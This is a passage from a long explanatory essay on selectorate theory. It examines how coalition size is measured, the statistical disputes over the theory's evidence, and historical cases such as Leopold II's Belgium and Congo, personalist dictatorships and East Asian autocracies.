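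This could make the model's estimate of the leader's surplus much too high, though the extra money would go to one man. It could also make a count of committee members misleading in the other direction, because the effective coalition may be smaller than the number of votes in the rules if a few powerful members can decide the outcome.

### Members with followers of their own

In the basic model, supporters act as individuals, so a general who changes sides takes nobody with him. The calculation with 204 officers assumed that each officer had to be persuaded separately.

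Whether we should count the generals or their officers depends on who controls the officers' loyalty. If a general can deliver his whole corps, the chair can buy its support by paying him, and W is close to the number of generals she needs. If his officers would abandon him over low pay or a lost war, she needs their support too, and W is in the hundreds. W could change during a crisis even if the committee stays the same.

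Bloc voting in India raises the same problem. In the talk published by Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita said that where there are blocs, leaders provide club goods as well as public and private ones. For an army, club goods might be better housing or a hospital reserved for one service. A junta could thus improve the lives of many thousands of soldiers while doing nothing for civilians. The division between public and private goods does not describe this outcome well.

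Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude from their work on blocs that the head of a one-party state has an incentive to create factions, because supporters make little effort for him unless they compete for rewards. The factions then produce rival leaders, who try to introduce term limits. A committee of faction leaders may therefore be harder to control than the same number of isolated supporters, and the basic model leaves this out.

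### Rulers who do not act as one person

Treating a committee as a joint leader assumes that its members agree, share the surplus by a fixed rule and never try to remove one another. If these assumptions fail, the number of rulers might matter.

Rule by committee might increase spending. Suppose each of seven generals can promise his own officers money from the common surplus. Each pays only a seventh of the cost of his promises, so he has reason to promise more than a sole ruler would. The committee might then keep less for itself, but the extra money would go mainly to private and club goods. This spending would not give the generals a new reason to serve people whose support they don't need.

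Rivalry inside the committee could also weaken the loyalty norm. In the model, nobody yet knows the challenger's affinities, so his backers cannot be sure of a lasting place in his coalition. But if the challenger has been a colleague for ten years, his friends may be confident that he would keep them. If everyone he needed were certain of a place, the leader would have to spend the entire revenue to keep their support, according to the model's equation. However, she can see the same friendships and may break up the group first, so the result could be a purge rather than a more generous budget.

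A larger committee can also find it harder to act against its chair. In the 2002 model, members choose as if their own votes could decide the outcome, so they don't leave the risk to someone else. In a real council, whoever first proposes removing the chair may be arrested. Nine members with a clear majority rule could then tolerate a leader whom five of them would rather replace, and the effective W would differ from the five votes the rule requires.

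A committee that meets regularly can help its members coordinate, which may benefit the leader too. Even if W and S stayed the same, a council might serve as the kind of court that, in Myerson's argument, makes a ruler's promises believable. This is a good reason to think the form of government matters beyond W and S, at least for relations within the elite. But a court of generals would enforce promises made to generals, and civilians would gain only if the generals had a reason to bargain for public goods.

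## Does coalition size predict public goods better than democracy does?

Countries whose governments need more supporters to stay in power tend to provide more public goods, but it is much less clear that the number of supporters is the reason. These countries are usually also richer and more democratic, and either could explain their better schools and longer lives. To test selectorate theory, researchers have to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy, which is difficult because they measure both with much of the same data.

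### The first measures of W and S

No government publishes a list of the supporters it cannot afford to lose. For *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors therefore estimated W from each country's institutions. Most of their information came from Polity, a dataset that rates how democratic or autocratic governments are. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, set out the coding rules. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

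- The government is not a military regime.
- The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- Polity rates recruitment to the top office as open.
- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives W one of five values from 0 to 1. The selectorate, S, has only three values. A country scores 0 if it has no legislature, 0.5 if it has an appointed one and 1 if it has an elected one.

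These scores are not based on a count of the coalition's members. If a military ruler went from needing the support of 1,000 officers to needing only ten, his country's W would stay the same unless one of the four conditions also changed.

Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew shows how far W can differ from a democracy score. It scores 0.75 on W but only 0.40 on the Polity democracy scale, rescaled from 0 to 1. Singapore had a civilian government and held elections, and a country without real party competition loses only one of the four points on W.

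The index has a different problem with India, where the bloc voting described earlier should make W smaller than free elections would suggest. None of the four conditions measures bloc voting. A civilian government that wins office in free and open elections gets at least three points, so India cannot score below 0.75, the same score as Lee's Singapore.

The measure of S has more serious faults. Although W cannot exceed S in the theory, Bormann and colleagues found that it does in 1,513 of the 12,459 country-years in the 2003 data. A civilian government without a legislature, for example, scores at least 0.25 on W and 0 on S. The 2003 book adjusted the ratio W/S to deal with zeros, but about 2,000 of the adjusted values are still above 1.

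W and W/S are also correlated at 0.99 in these data, so a regression can hardly distinguish them. The theory makes separate predictions about coalition size and the loyalty norm, but the 2003 data can effectively test only one.

### What the 2003 book found

The book's authors tested the theory with regressions, which estimate how an outcome differs between countries with different values of W when other measured factors are the same. Clarke and Stone (2006), in a draft of *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, quote the main results before disputing them. Compared with countries at the bottom of the W scale, those at the top had:

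- nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy;
- 20 to 40 per cent less illiteracy;
- civil liberties and political rights four to six points better on seven-point scales.

They also had higher government spending, less corruption and fewer wars.

The book illustrates its results for economic growth with two hypothetical countries, both starting with an income of $2,000 per person. The one with a large coalition grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster and reaches $23,627 after a century, while the other is still at $2,000. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggested that institutional differences might almost be enough to explain the income gap between North and South Korea.

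They also claimed that coalition size predicted public goods better than democracy did. They reported that each of the goods they considered most important, such as civil liberties and peace, was more strongly associated with W than with the other features of a country's institutions.

The result for political rights looks almost too strong. One estimate was more than 100 times its standard error (its margin of statistical uncertainty), when about twice is usually enough to count as significant. A likely reason is that the W index partly measures political rights, since it gives points for competitive elections and parties. Life expectancy and literacy don't have this problem, so they are better tests.

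### How residualization credited W with the effects of democracy

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors expected critics to object that W was just another measure of democracy, since the two have a correlation of about 0.8. They tried to answer this by controlling for democracy through residualization. Clarke and Stone showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that this technique does not control for democracy at all in the estimate for W.

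An ordinary regression that includes both variables compares countries with the same democracy score but different values of W. If people in these countries live equally long, the regression gives W no credit for life expectancy. Residualization has an extra stage:

1. Predict each country's democracy score from its coalition and selectorate scores.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder, called the residual, is how much more or less democratic the country is than its other scores would suggest.
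3. Run the main regression with the residual in place of the democracy score.

The residual is uncorrelated with W because the second step removes everything that democracy and W have in common. Any effect they share is therefore attributed to W.

Suppose, in an imaginary world, that life expectancy L depends only on democracy D, and that W has no effect:

L = 60 + 10D

Suppose also that each country's democracy score is its coalition score plus a residual v, so that D = W + v. Then

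L = 60 + 10W + 10v

In a regression on W and v, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest would appear to add ten years of life, even though the true effect is zero by assumption.

More generally, let b be the effect of W, c the effect of democracy, and γ the amount by which democracy rises with each unit of W. Residualization gives W a coefficient of b + γc instead of b, just as leaving democracy out of the regression does. Clarke and Stone checked this with government spending. The coefficient on W was 7.76 both when W was the only variable and when they added the democracy residual.

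The book had treated income the same way, so the estimates for W also included the effects of income. In the savings regression, the coefficient on W was 12.64. Omitting democracy had lowered it by 7.82, and omitting income had raised it by 23.04. Without the net error of 15.22, the coefficient is −2.58.

### What changed on re-estimation

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results from the book's two main empirical chapters, using the actual control variables instead of residuals. The coefficient on W or W/S lost statistical significance in 28 cases and was significant with the opposite sign in another five, so 33 of the 70 results no longer supported the theory. Residualization had exaggerated the effect in 64 cases.

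The table gives the coefficients on W for some of these outcomes. Each is the estimated difference in the outcome between the bottom and the top of the W scale.

| Outcome | 2003 estimate | Re-estimate | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending, % of GDP | 2.32 | −4.47 | Significant, opposite sign |
| Savings | 12.64 | −2.58 | Not significant |
| Annual economic growth | 1.73 | −0.50 | Not significant |
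| Political rights, seven-point scale | 5.85 | 1.23 | Significant, much smaller |
| Illiteracy | −36.41 | −12.55 | Significant, about a third as large |
| Life expectancy, years | 13.45 | 2.74 | Significant, about a fifth as large |
| Corruption index (higher is cleaner) | 4.87 | 0.68 | Not significant |

The reversal for government spending is the most striking, and income seems to account for more of it than democracy does. In the savings data, the logarithm of income rises by 3.69 and democracy by 1.01 across the range of W. If the relationships are similar in the spending data, omitting income added about 3.9 to the coefficient on W and omitting democracy added about 2.9, which together nearly match the total change of 6.8.

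Spending as a share of GDP is not a very good test of the theory, because the model predicts spending as a share of the leader's revenue. A ruler who collects half the national income and keeps most of it could still have a larger budget, relative to GDP, than an honest government with low taxes. The 2.32 and the −4.47 are therefore weak evidence of how much money leaders keep.

The evidence on health and education held up better. In their 2006 draft, Clarke and Stone reported that three of the book's four education results and seven of its ten public health results remained significant, although most of the effects were much smaller. The book's estimate of the effect on life expectancy was more than four times too large, but the corrected difference of nearly three years between countries with similar incomes and democracy scores would still matter a great deal.

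None of the three results on private goods held up. The effect almost disappeared for corruption. The estimates for black markets and for construction, which the book treats as a convenient way to hide payments to allies, fell by only about a fifth and a quarter but became much less precise. Clarke and Stone describe these results as support for no effect, but it would be safer to call them inconclusive.

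Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell's work on representation. It is the share of the electorate that voted for the governing parties, and it covers 20 countries between 1967 and 1994. Only two results, for income and openness to trade, supported the theory. Ten contradicted it, and 17 were not significant.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears from the totals. Powell's data come from democracies, but the theory predicts the largest differences between democracies and autocracies. Governments can also include more parties than they need, so the votes behind a government may exceed W, the size of the winning coalition.

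### Is democracy a separate cause or a result of W?

Clarke and Stone report that, in a private communication, Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors defended residualization on the grounds that democracy is itself a result of W. If so, controlling for democracy can hide part of W's effect. For example, if a large coalition leads to a free press and a free press leads to better clinics, comparing only countries with equally free presses removes part of the effect of coalition size.

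Clarke and Stone correctly reply that residualization does not solve this problem. Researchers don't need to control for democracy if it is only a channel through which W works, but they do if it also has other causes that affect public goods. Residualization does not control for it. Still, Clarke and Stone's corrected estimates could understate W's effect if W produces some of what the democracy score measures.

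The same applies to income. Selectorate theory predicts that large coalitions make countries richer, so holding income constant could hide part of their benefit. But wealth also seems to affect institutions. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) cites Przeworski and Limongi's finding that transitions to democracy become permanent once countries are rich enough. A regression that leaves out income would therefore attribute some of wealth's effects to W. The true effect of W could lie between the estimates with and without income, though other omitted causes could put it outside that range.

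Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but rejected the conclusion that coalition size (W) does not predict public and private goods. They ran new tests on 31 outcomes, controlling for the other elements of democracy without using residuals. The coefficient on W was significant and had the predicted sign for 28 of the 31. For 25 of them, W also explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

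The two sides controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone used a democracy score that shares several components with W, such as competition for the top office. In an ordinary regression, the variation that two variables share counts toward neither one's estimated effect. Morrow and colleagues controlled only for the parts of democracy outside W, so any effect of the shared components was attributed to W. Selectorate theorists treat open competition for office as a sign of a large coalition, while many other political scientists treat it as part of democracy. If this competition improves public health, we cannot determine from the regressions which description is correct.

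The count of 28 out of 31 also overstates the independent evidence. Countries with low infant mortality usually have high life expectancy and literacy too, so a success on one of these outcomes makes success on the others more likely.

### Newer measures of coalition size

The dispute over residualization did not improve the crude measures. Bormann and colleagues cite Ryan Kennedy's 2009 article *Survival and Accountability*, a review of the empirical support for selectorate theory, for a more general critique of these measures. Better statistics cannot fix a variable that fails to measure the coalition, and this problem affects the 2008 reply as much as the 2003 book.

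Bormann and colleagues tried to replace the old scores with shares of the population. They define S as the share outside the ethnic groups that face political discrimination, and W as the combined share of the ethnic groups represented in the executive. W can then take any value between 0 and S, so the impossible cases disappear. However, a dictator who appoints ministers from his own ethnic group appears to depend on all its members, even if he needs only a few of its generals. They used the measure to study which governments receive foreign aid, so their study does not settle the argument about public goods.

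Bueno de Mesquita and Smith introduced their own replacement in 2022. It uses data from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions and covers nearly every country since 1789. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* lists four components:

- the autonomy of the body that monitors elections;
- the autonomy of opposition parties;
- the barriers to forming or taking part in a political party;
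- how far succession is closed, by heredity or within a military or single-party system.

For each component, the researchers take a country's difference from the average and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries vary. If z₁ to z₄ are the results, the index is

w = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

They then rescale it so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

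W = (w − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The new index has thousands of possible values instead of five, so it can register small reforms that the old one missed. But it measures how open coalition membership is, which only indirectly indicates how many members there are. Its fourth component is the highest of the hereditary, military and party ratings. A royal family and a ruling party can therefore get the same score for closed succession, however many princes or party secretaries the ruler has to satisfy.

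In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared their new index, W, with eight widely used measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. They used the Akaike information criterion, which scores a statistical model on how closely it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. They also used the Vuong test, which tests whether one of two models fits significantly better than the other. By these standards, W generally outperformed the eight alternatives across all countries, and also within democracies and nondemocracies separately.

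The result within nondemocracies is the most useful of these. If W only separated democracies from dictatorships, it should lose its advantage among dictatorships alone. But dictatorships also differ in whether they allow opposition parties and hold partly free elections, and three of the four components measure such differences. The result shows that these differences help to predict policy. It does not show that a dictator with 1,000 essential supporters governs better than one with ten, because the index does not count essential supporters.

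Some outcomes may also overlap with the components. Political rights and freedom of assembly are hard to separate from the autonomy of opposition parties, so a close fit with those outcomes proves little. Overlap is much less of a concern for infant mortality or school enrolment. A subtler risk is that experts who think well of a government may rate both its elections and its public services too highly.

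### Do the results show cause?

Better fit does not establish that a large coalition causes a government to provide more public goods. The Vuong test and the Akaike criterion compare how well measures match the observed pattern, and a measure could match it well because some third factor affects both institutions and policy. An index with many values may also fit better than a cruder one because it contains more detail.

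Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own work on institutional change gives a reason for caution. They argue that leaders who fear a popular revolt expand the winning coalition, while leaders who fear a coup shrink it. A leader who fears revolt might also build clinics to calm the public, and they say she may then have to enlarge her coalition to match her new spending. The threat of revolt would then produce both the clinics and the larger coalition. The clinics would come first, but a regression might make them look like an effect of coalition size.

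Their evidence covers about 7,500 country-years in 164 countries. They first estimated the risk of a coup or revolution in each country and year, then examined how institutions changed over the next two years. They report that the estimated risks predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. If they are right, differences in coalition size partly result from decisions by leaders who were changing their policies at the same time.

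Mathew Wong (2017) came closer to testing for causation. He treated Hong Kong's change of sovereignty in 1997 as an outside shock to its political system and used Singapore, which had no such change, for comparison. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Singapore from the change in Hong Kong to remove trends common to both. Public goods increased with the size of the winning coalition, as the theory predicts. Private goods changed only if supporters' loyalty changed too.

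Wong's design also separated coalition size from loyalty, which the 2003 data could hardly do. But it compares only two cities, and the handover changed much in Hong Kong besides the number of supporters its leaders needed. The Asian financial crisis also began in the same year, and the comparison removes its effects only if the crisis hit both economies in much the same way.

Laboratory experiments avoid these difficulties. In Bausch's experiment on supporters' rewards, leaders played a game against other groups and divided the winnings among their members, who then voted on whether to keep their leader. Leaders who needed many votes relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to reward particular members. The participants had no free press or independent courts, so these cannot explain the difference.

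That is good evidence that the size of the required coalition can change how a leader spends, but it cannot show how large the effect is in a real country.

More recent work with national data has not settled the question either. Melnick and colleagues' results support the theory, but two of the three authors helped to develop it. Their combined outcome measure also includes freedom of assembly, which overlaps with party competition, a component of both indexes of W.

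*Who Rules?* (2025) instead studies the groups that actually supported regimes from 1789 to 2020. It examines how long regimes survive, so it does not test whether they provide public goods. According to a V-Dem policy brief, Knutsen and colleagues argue in work on the same subject that a coalition's diversity matters as well as its size. Diversity could also matter for public goods. A thousand officers from one army might be content with a military hospital, while a thousand supporters from different regions and occupations would have more use for a public one.

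## Do real cases separate coalition size from the number of rulers?

Real cases only partly separate coalition size from the number of rulers, because rulers who need few supporters usually share power with few people as well. Some researchers have followed one ruler who needed many supporters in one country and few in another. Others have compared dictatorships, where coalitions are generally small, by whether one person rules alone or a party or an officer corps shares power.

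### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State, in central Africa, from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at the same time.

In Belgium, Leopold governed with ministers who needed the backing of an elected parliament. He twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he openly regretted the limits on his power. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote. Even so, Belgium scores as more democratic than the European average for most of these years in Polity, the dataset behind the first measures of W.

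Ordinary Belgians gained a good deal during Leopold's reign. Workers won the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that barred children under 12 from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day. He also helped promote universal male suffrage.

Leopold never set foot in the Congo. He relied on an armed force there, the Force Publique, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identified in 2001 as his winning coalition. Its members earned low salaries and depended heavily on commissions for the wealth they delivered. They enforced rubber quotas by beating, mutilating and killing people, and they collected severed hands as proof that they had killed rebels. As many as ten million people may have died, according to the histories that Bueno de Mesquita cites.

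The Congolese got almost nothing in return. Leopold's administration built roads only where they helped to move rubber, and it sent the territory virtually no goods except weapons for the Force Publique. This lopsided trade led outsiders, especially the campaigner Edmund Morel, to discover that Leopold was growing rich on slave labour. By 1908 the evidence of atrocities had become undeniable, and he had to cede the Congo to the Belgian state.

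Selectorate theory predicts roughly this pattern. The commissions were private goods, and they cost the king little because the Force Publique extracted the wealth from the population. Leopold kept an enormous surplus. His character cannot explain the contrast between the two countries, since he ruled both.

### What else differed between Belgium and the Congo?

Comparing Leopold's rule in Belgium with his rule in the Congo holds the man constant but not the number of rulers. He shared power with ministers and a parliament in Belgium, and he ruled the Congo alone. Someone who believed that one-man rule was the real danger, however many supporters the ruler needed, would have predicted the same contrast.

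It is also unclear whether Leopold was "the leader" of Belgium in the theory's sense. His crown was hereditary, so no challenger could take it by promising Leopold's supporters a better deal, but he lacked the authority to govern as he liked. Treating the prime minister as Belgium's leader would suit the theory better, but the two countries would then have different leaders, and comparing them would no longer be a natural experiment.

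The labour reforms also fit the theory poorly. Belgium adopted universal male suffrage only in 1893, so the measures of 1873, 1886 and 1889 mainly helped people who had no vote. The small electorate of property owners had little use for a right to strike. Fear of unrest may explain these reforms better than coalition size does.

Bueno de Mesquita also claims that Leopold strengthened Belgium's economic growth, citing a regression on the country's energy consumption from 1830 to 1991. The published coefficients seem to show the opposite. The logarithm of consumption rises by about 0.04 a year outside Leopold's reign but only about 0.02 a year during it. The comparison is also not a fair test of Leopold's effect on growth, because most of the other years are in the twentieth century.

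Race, distance and colonial rule are rival explanations for what happened in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita examines race by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the independent Congo (later Zaire) in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu was Congolese and lived among the people he ruled, but he too relied on a small coalition. He soon ended competitive elections and apparently stole much of the country's foreign aid. Income per person stayed well below the African average, and torture was more widespread than in most of Africa, based on Amnesty International's assessments.

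Predatory rule in the Congo therefore did not require a foreign king or a racial difference between ruler and ruled. Racism may still have mattered a lot under Leopold, because two rulers can do similar harm for different reasons. Mobutu also inherited a country that colonial rulers had organised for extraction, and he had copper and foreign aid to pay for his rule. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that racism may have played a part but considers other factors more important.

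The handover of 1908 may be a more informative comparison than Mobutu. Control of the Congo passed from Leopold alone to a Belgian government that answered to a parliament. Bueno de Mesquita describes Belgian rule as a significant improvement, though still bad. Race and distance cannot explain the improvement, since the Congo remained a distant colony under white rule. But the handover doesn't separate coalition size from the number of rulers, because both grew, and foreign scrutiny had also increased. It is also unclear why a larger coalition in Belgium would help the Congolese, who had no place in it.

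### Personalist rule and economic growth

In a personalist dictatorship, one person, rather than a party or an officer corps, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. If the number of rulers matters separately from the size of the winning coalition, personalist dictators should govern worse than parties or juntas that need equally few supporters.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025; working paper, revised January 2026) compares economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Democracies grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year. Institutionalised autocracies, in which a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler, grew by 2.31 per cent, and personalist autocracies by 1.37 per cent. At those rates, incomes would roughly triple over fifty years in an institutionalised autocracy and double in a personalist one.

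These averages could reflect other differences between the countries. Blattman and colleagues therefore followed each country over time and estimated how its income changed when its type of government changed. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that affected all countries in the same year. They also controlled for each country's income in the previous four years, because economic downturns often come before a change of regime.

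The table gives seven estimates of the difference in income per person between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year. The estimates use six measures of personalism, one of them with two definitions of autocracy.

| Measure of personalism | What it covers | Difference in income |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation (two pairings) | Offices held by the ruler and relatives, freedom from party and army | −1.0% and −1.1%, both significant |
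| Veto players | Branches of government that can block policy | −0.9%, significant |
| Regime category | Whether experts class the regime as personalist | −0.6%, not significant |
| Latent personalism | The ruler's relations with the party, army and security forces | +0.1%, not significant |
| Executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.1%, not significant |
| Presidentialism | Concentration of power in the executive, especially in law | +0.2%, not significant |

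Only three of the seven estimates show a clear penalty. The measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.12 to 0.46 among autocracies, and differ on whether Mao's China was personalist. The safer finding is that whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, personalist regimes accounted for the gap.

None of these measures counts rulers. Blattman and colleagues define personalism as the concentration of power in one ruler or a small elite, so a clique of five could qualify. Power consolidation depends partly on how many offices the ruler holds and how free he is from his party and army. A ruler with that freedom may need fewer supporters, and his colleagues may be unable to dismiss him. The veto-player measure comes closest to counting the people who share power, but a ruler who needs a legislature's consent has to satisfy its members, which may enlarge the coalition. The main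 regressions do not control for W, so they cannot separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of how many people share power.

The results for health and education bear more directly on selectorate theory. With power consolidation as the measure, child mortality was about 0.1 per cent higher in institutionalised autocracies than in democracies in the first year, and another 0.1 per cent higher in personalist ones. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the total difference between democracies and personalist regimes was. Primary-school enrolment fell in a similar way, by 0.4 and then 0.6 per cent. We would expect this gradual decline whether it was the coalition or the number of people sharing power that shrank at each step.

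The growth results are harder for selectorate theorists to explain. Institutionalised autocracies presumably have much smaller coalitions than democracies, yet their incomes were not significantly lower in any of the seven estimates. They may still have performed worse, since the margin of error in the first pairing allows for a loss of about 0.6 per cent in the first year.

A longer historical study, *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, covers more than 180 polities and goes back as far as 1789. It suggests that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, and that growth was higher where ruling parties were more institutionalised. These findings could reflect the number of rulers, since monarchs and personalist dictators tend to rule alone, or coalition size, since a well-organised party can give more people the power to install or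 remove a leader.

### Can the ruling group survive without its leader?

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu 2007) explains good and bad autocracies with a model in which the number of rulers is always one. In the model, how well an autocracy is governed depends on whether the insiders who keep the leader in office could dismiss him and still hold on to power. Besley and Kudamatsu call these insiders the selectorate, but they resemble what selectorate theorists call the winning coalition, so "ruling group" is a clearer name here.

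In the model, the population consists of two rival groups, one of which is in power. The leader chooses between a policy that benefits everyone and one that harms them but enriches him. The ruling group then decides whether to keep him. If it dismisses him, the rival group gets a chance to take over.

Let q be the probability that the ruling group stays in power after dismissing its leader, and let D be what each member would lose if the rivals won. Let B be the value of good policy to each member, and π the probability that a new leader would be honest. The group dismisses a bad leader if

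(1 − q)D < πB

The left side is the expected loss if the rivals take power, and the right side is the expected gain from a better leader. Suppose good policy is worth 10 to each member and a new leader has a 30 per cent chance of being honest, so the expected gain is 3. Suppose also that a rival government would leave each member 20 worse off. If q is 0.9, the expected loss is 2 and the group dismisses the bad leader. If q is 0.8, the expected loss is 4 and it keeps him. A dishonest leader can work this out in advance, so he always chooses the bad policy when q is 0.8. When q is 0.9, he chooses it only if the private gain outweighs losing his job.

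Besley and Kudamatsu represent personal rule by setting q to 0, so the ruling group loses power when its leader does. In this example, each member would then lose 20 by dismissing him, for an expected gain of 3, so they would tolerate almost anything he did. A personalist dictator could therefore govern worse than a party leader who needs the same number of supporters.

The size of the group still matters, because a leader may try to bribe its members. When q is 0.9, each member gains 1 on balance from dismissing him, so he would have to pay each at least 1 to stay. If his office is worth 100 to him, he can afford to bribe ten people but not a thousand. A large group therefore helps by making it too expensive for a bad leader to buy off the people who could remove him, which is a different reason from the one selectorate theory gives.

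To find successful autocracies, Besley and Kudamatsu divided countries' histories into regimes, or periods with unchanged political institutions, and kept those that lasted at least five years. Among the 313 regimes with growth data, the fastest-growing fifth included 35 autocracies and fewer democracies. Successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Their ruling groups also seem to have found ways to name a successor without losing power when a leader died of natural causes. Natural deaths are useful evidence because they change the leader without anyone deciding to remove him.

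This is more direct evidence that having a removable leader matters than the studies of personalism provide. But selectorate theory also predicts frequent changes of leader when W is large relative to S. The causation might also be reversed, with growth making it easier for a ruling group to survive a succession.

Chile's military dictatorship fits poorly with the expectation that personalist rule fails. Besley and Kudamatsu include it among the autocracies that did well in at least two of growth, health and education. Blattman and colleagues report that measures of personalism are broadly consistent in classifying Chile under Augusto Pinochet as a personalist dictatorship.

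### East Asian governments with small coalitions

Gallagher and Hanson argue that, under selectorate theory, communist countries should all resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. China and Vietnam also repressed political opposition, but their economies grew quickly and poverty fell sharply. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had earlier combined authoritarian government with rapid development.

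In a related conference paper, *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) looked at moments when economic policy in the region changed course. China turned towards markets after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986. They found no evidence that W or S, on the theory's own measures, changed in a way that could explain either shift.

They make a similar point about Korea. North Korea's economy kept pace with the South's in the early decades and began its long decline in the late 1970s, when South Korea was still a dictatorship. If institutions explain most of the income gap, as selectorate theorists suggested, the ones that mattered at first were not those of a large-coalition democracy.

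Hanson and Gallagher attribute these differences to who belonged to the coalition. In Taiwan and South Korea, land reform broke the power of traditional elites, and the state then reached an accommodation with private business. In North Korea, the coalition consisted of the ruling family, party elites and military officials, and attempted reforms still protected the army and heavy industry.

The basic selectorate model assumes that everyone has the same preferences for public and private goods, so ten factory owners would get the same mix as ten generals. But the factory owners might want ports, a reliable power supply and workers who can read, all of which would benefit many other people. A small coalition could then produce a lot of development without caring about the public.

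Chiang Kai-shek's career could test this idea. He ruled China for 20 years and then Taiwan for 25, and Bueno de Mesquita lists him with Leopold as one of the few people who have led more than one country. According to Hanson and Gallagher, his Nationalist Party became freer from traditional elites when it left the mainland. The ruler stayed the same and the coalition was probably small in both places, but its membership changed. However, much else changed too, including that a civil war ended and American aid arrived.

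Gallagher and Hanson also object that the theory treats public goods such as schools, clinics and freedom of assembly as a single quantity, so a leader who provides more of one must provide more of the others. This assumption rules out the cases of China and Vietnam, which expanded their economies while withholding political freedom.

The number of rulers does not explain the region's growth much better. China's growth accelerated after Mao, under a government that Blattman and colleagues describe as relatively institutionalised. But Taiwan and South Korea developed rapidly under dominant individual rulers, Chiang and Park Chung-hee.

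Nobody has a reliable count of the essential supporters in any of these governments, because no formal rule specifies whose support a leader needs. This weakens Hanson and Gallagher's case as well as the theory. They think the coalitions in Taiwan and South Korea were arguably no larger than those of their communist neighbours, but they cannot show it. They also describe control over personnel and resources as more diffuse in the capitalist dictatorships, which might mean that more people there could threaten the leader. The five-step index of W is too coarse to show which coalitions were larger.

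### The selectorate theorists' answer

Bueno de Mesquita's best answer is that rulers with small coalitions can spend their surplus on the public if they choose. He names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who seem to have been civic-minded, but he believes they were unusual. In his view, most autocrats loot their countries, and others, such as Mao and Fidel Castro, seem to have wanted to help the poor but did great damage with their policies.

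On this account, the performance of governments with small coalitions should vary widely, because it depends so much on the ruler's wishes and judgement. Blattman and colleagues did find much more variation in growth among both types of autocracy than among democracies, and Besley and Kudamatsu found more very good and more very bad performers among autocracies. One successful autocrat is therefore not a counterexample to the theory.

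A leader's civic spirit is a less convincing explanation when success outlasts the leader. If China's growth had depended on Deng's, it should have been at risk when he died, but it continued for decades under his successors. South Korea and Taiwan also kept growing after Park and Chiang. Besley and Kudamatsu's evidence on succession suggests a more durable cause, such as a ruling group that could replace its leaders. Another possibility is a coalition whose members profited from growth.

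Selectorate theorists could reply that the coalitions in these countries were larger than they looked. In their 2001 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues noted that Taiwan under Chiang scored 0.25 on W but only 0.10 on democracy, so its coalition size would favour somewhat more public-spirited policy than its democracy score suggests. But a score of 0.25 is one point out of four, which is hardly enough to predict one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. For the reply to work, selectorate theorists would need to count the essential supporters without using the country's economic success as evidence of how many there were.

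## When would a small coalition still bring public goods, or a large one fail to?

A leader with a small coalition may still provide public goods if those goods raise the income she can tax or prevent a revolt. If a leader with a large coalition can restrict services to its members, she may fail to provide public goods. The basic model excludes these possibilities because it fixes revenue, gives people outside the selectorate no way to act, and lets the leader offer only public and private goods.

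### Services for supporters only

Arena and Nicoletti attribute the prediction that large coalitions bring public goods to a few "peculiar" modelling choices, and they say the same of the theory's explanation of why democracies rarely fight one another. The theory's core assumptions don't require everything a leader provides to go either to the whole country or to individual supporters.

Adding a club good to the 2002 model shows how much such a choice can matter, though this variation is an illustration, not Arena and Nicoletti's own model. In the earlier example, a leader with 500,000 supporters in a selectorate of a million had to spend 98 per cent of her revenue, nearly all of it on public goods at $1,000 per unit. Suppose she could instead limit the same services to her supporters, which would cost $900 per unit because fewer people would use them. Her supporters like both versions equally,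 so she chooses the cheaper one.

People outside the coalition then get nothing, and the leader's spending falls to 3.3 per cent of revenue. Supporters are much more reluctant to defect, because a defector now has an even chance of losing everything the government gives him, whereas before he risked only about $4 a year in private goods. The leader keeps $967 million a year, as much as the ruler with 1,000 supporters did.

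If restricting the services raised their cost to $1,100 per unit, she would open them to everyone and the earlier result would return. (She might gain in the long run by committing to exclusion, but in the model her choice in one round does not change what supporters expect in the next.) The prediction therefore depends on whether serving only supporters is cheaper. It is hard to exclude anyone from clean air or national defence, whereas each extra user of clinics, housing or irrigation costs money.

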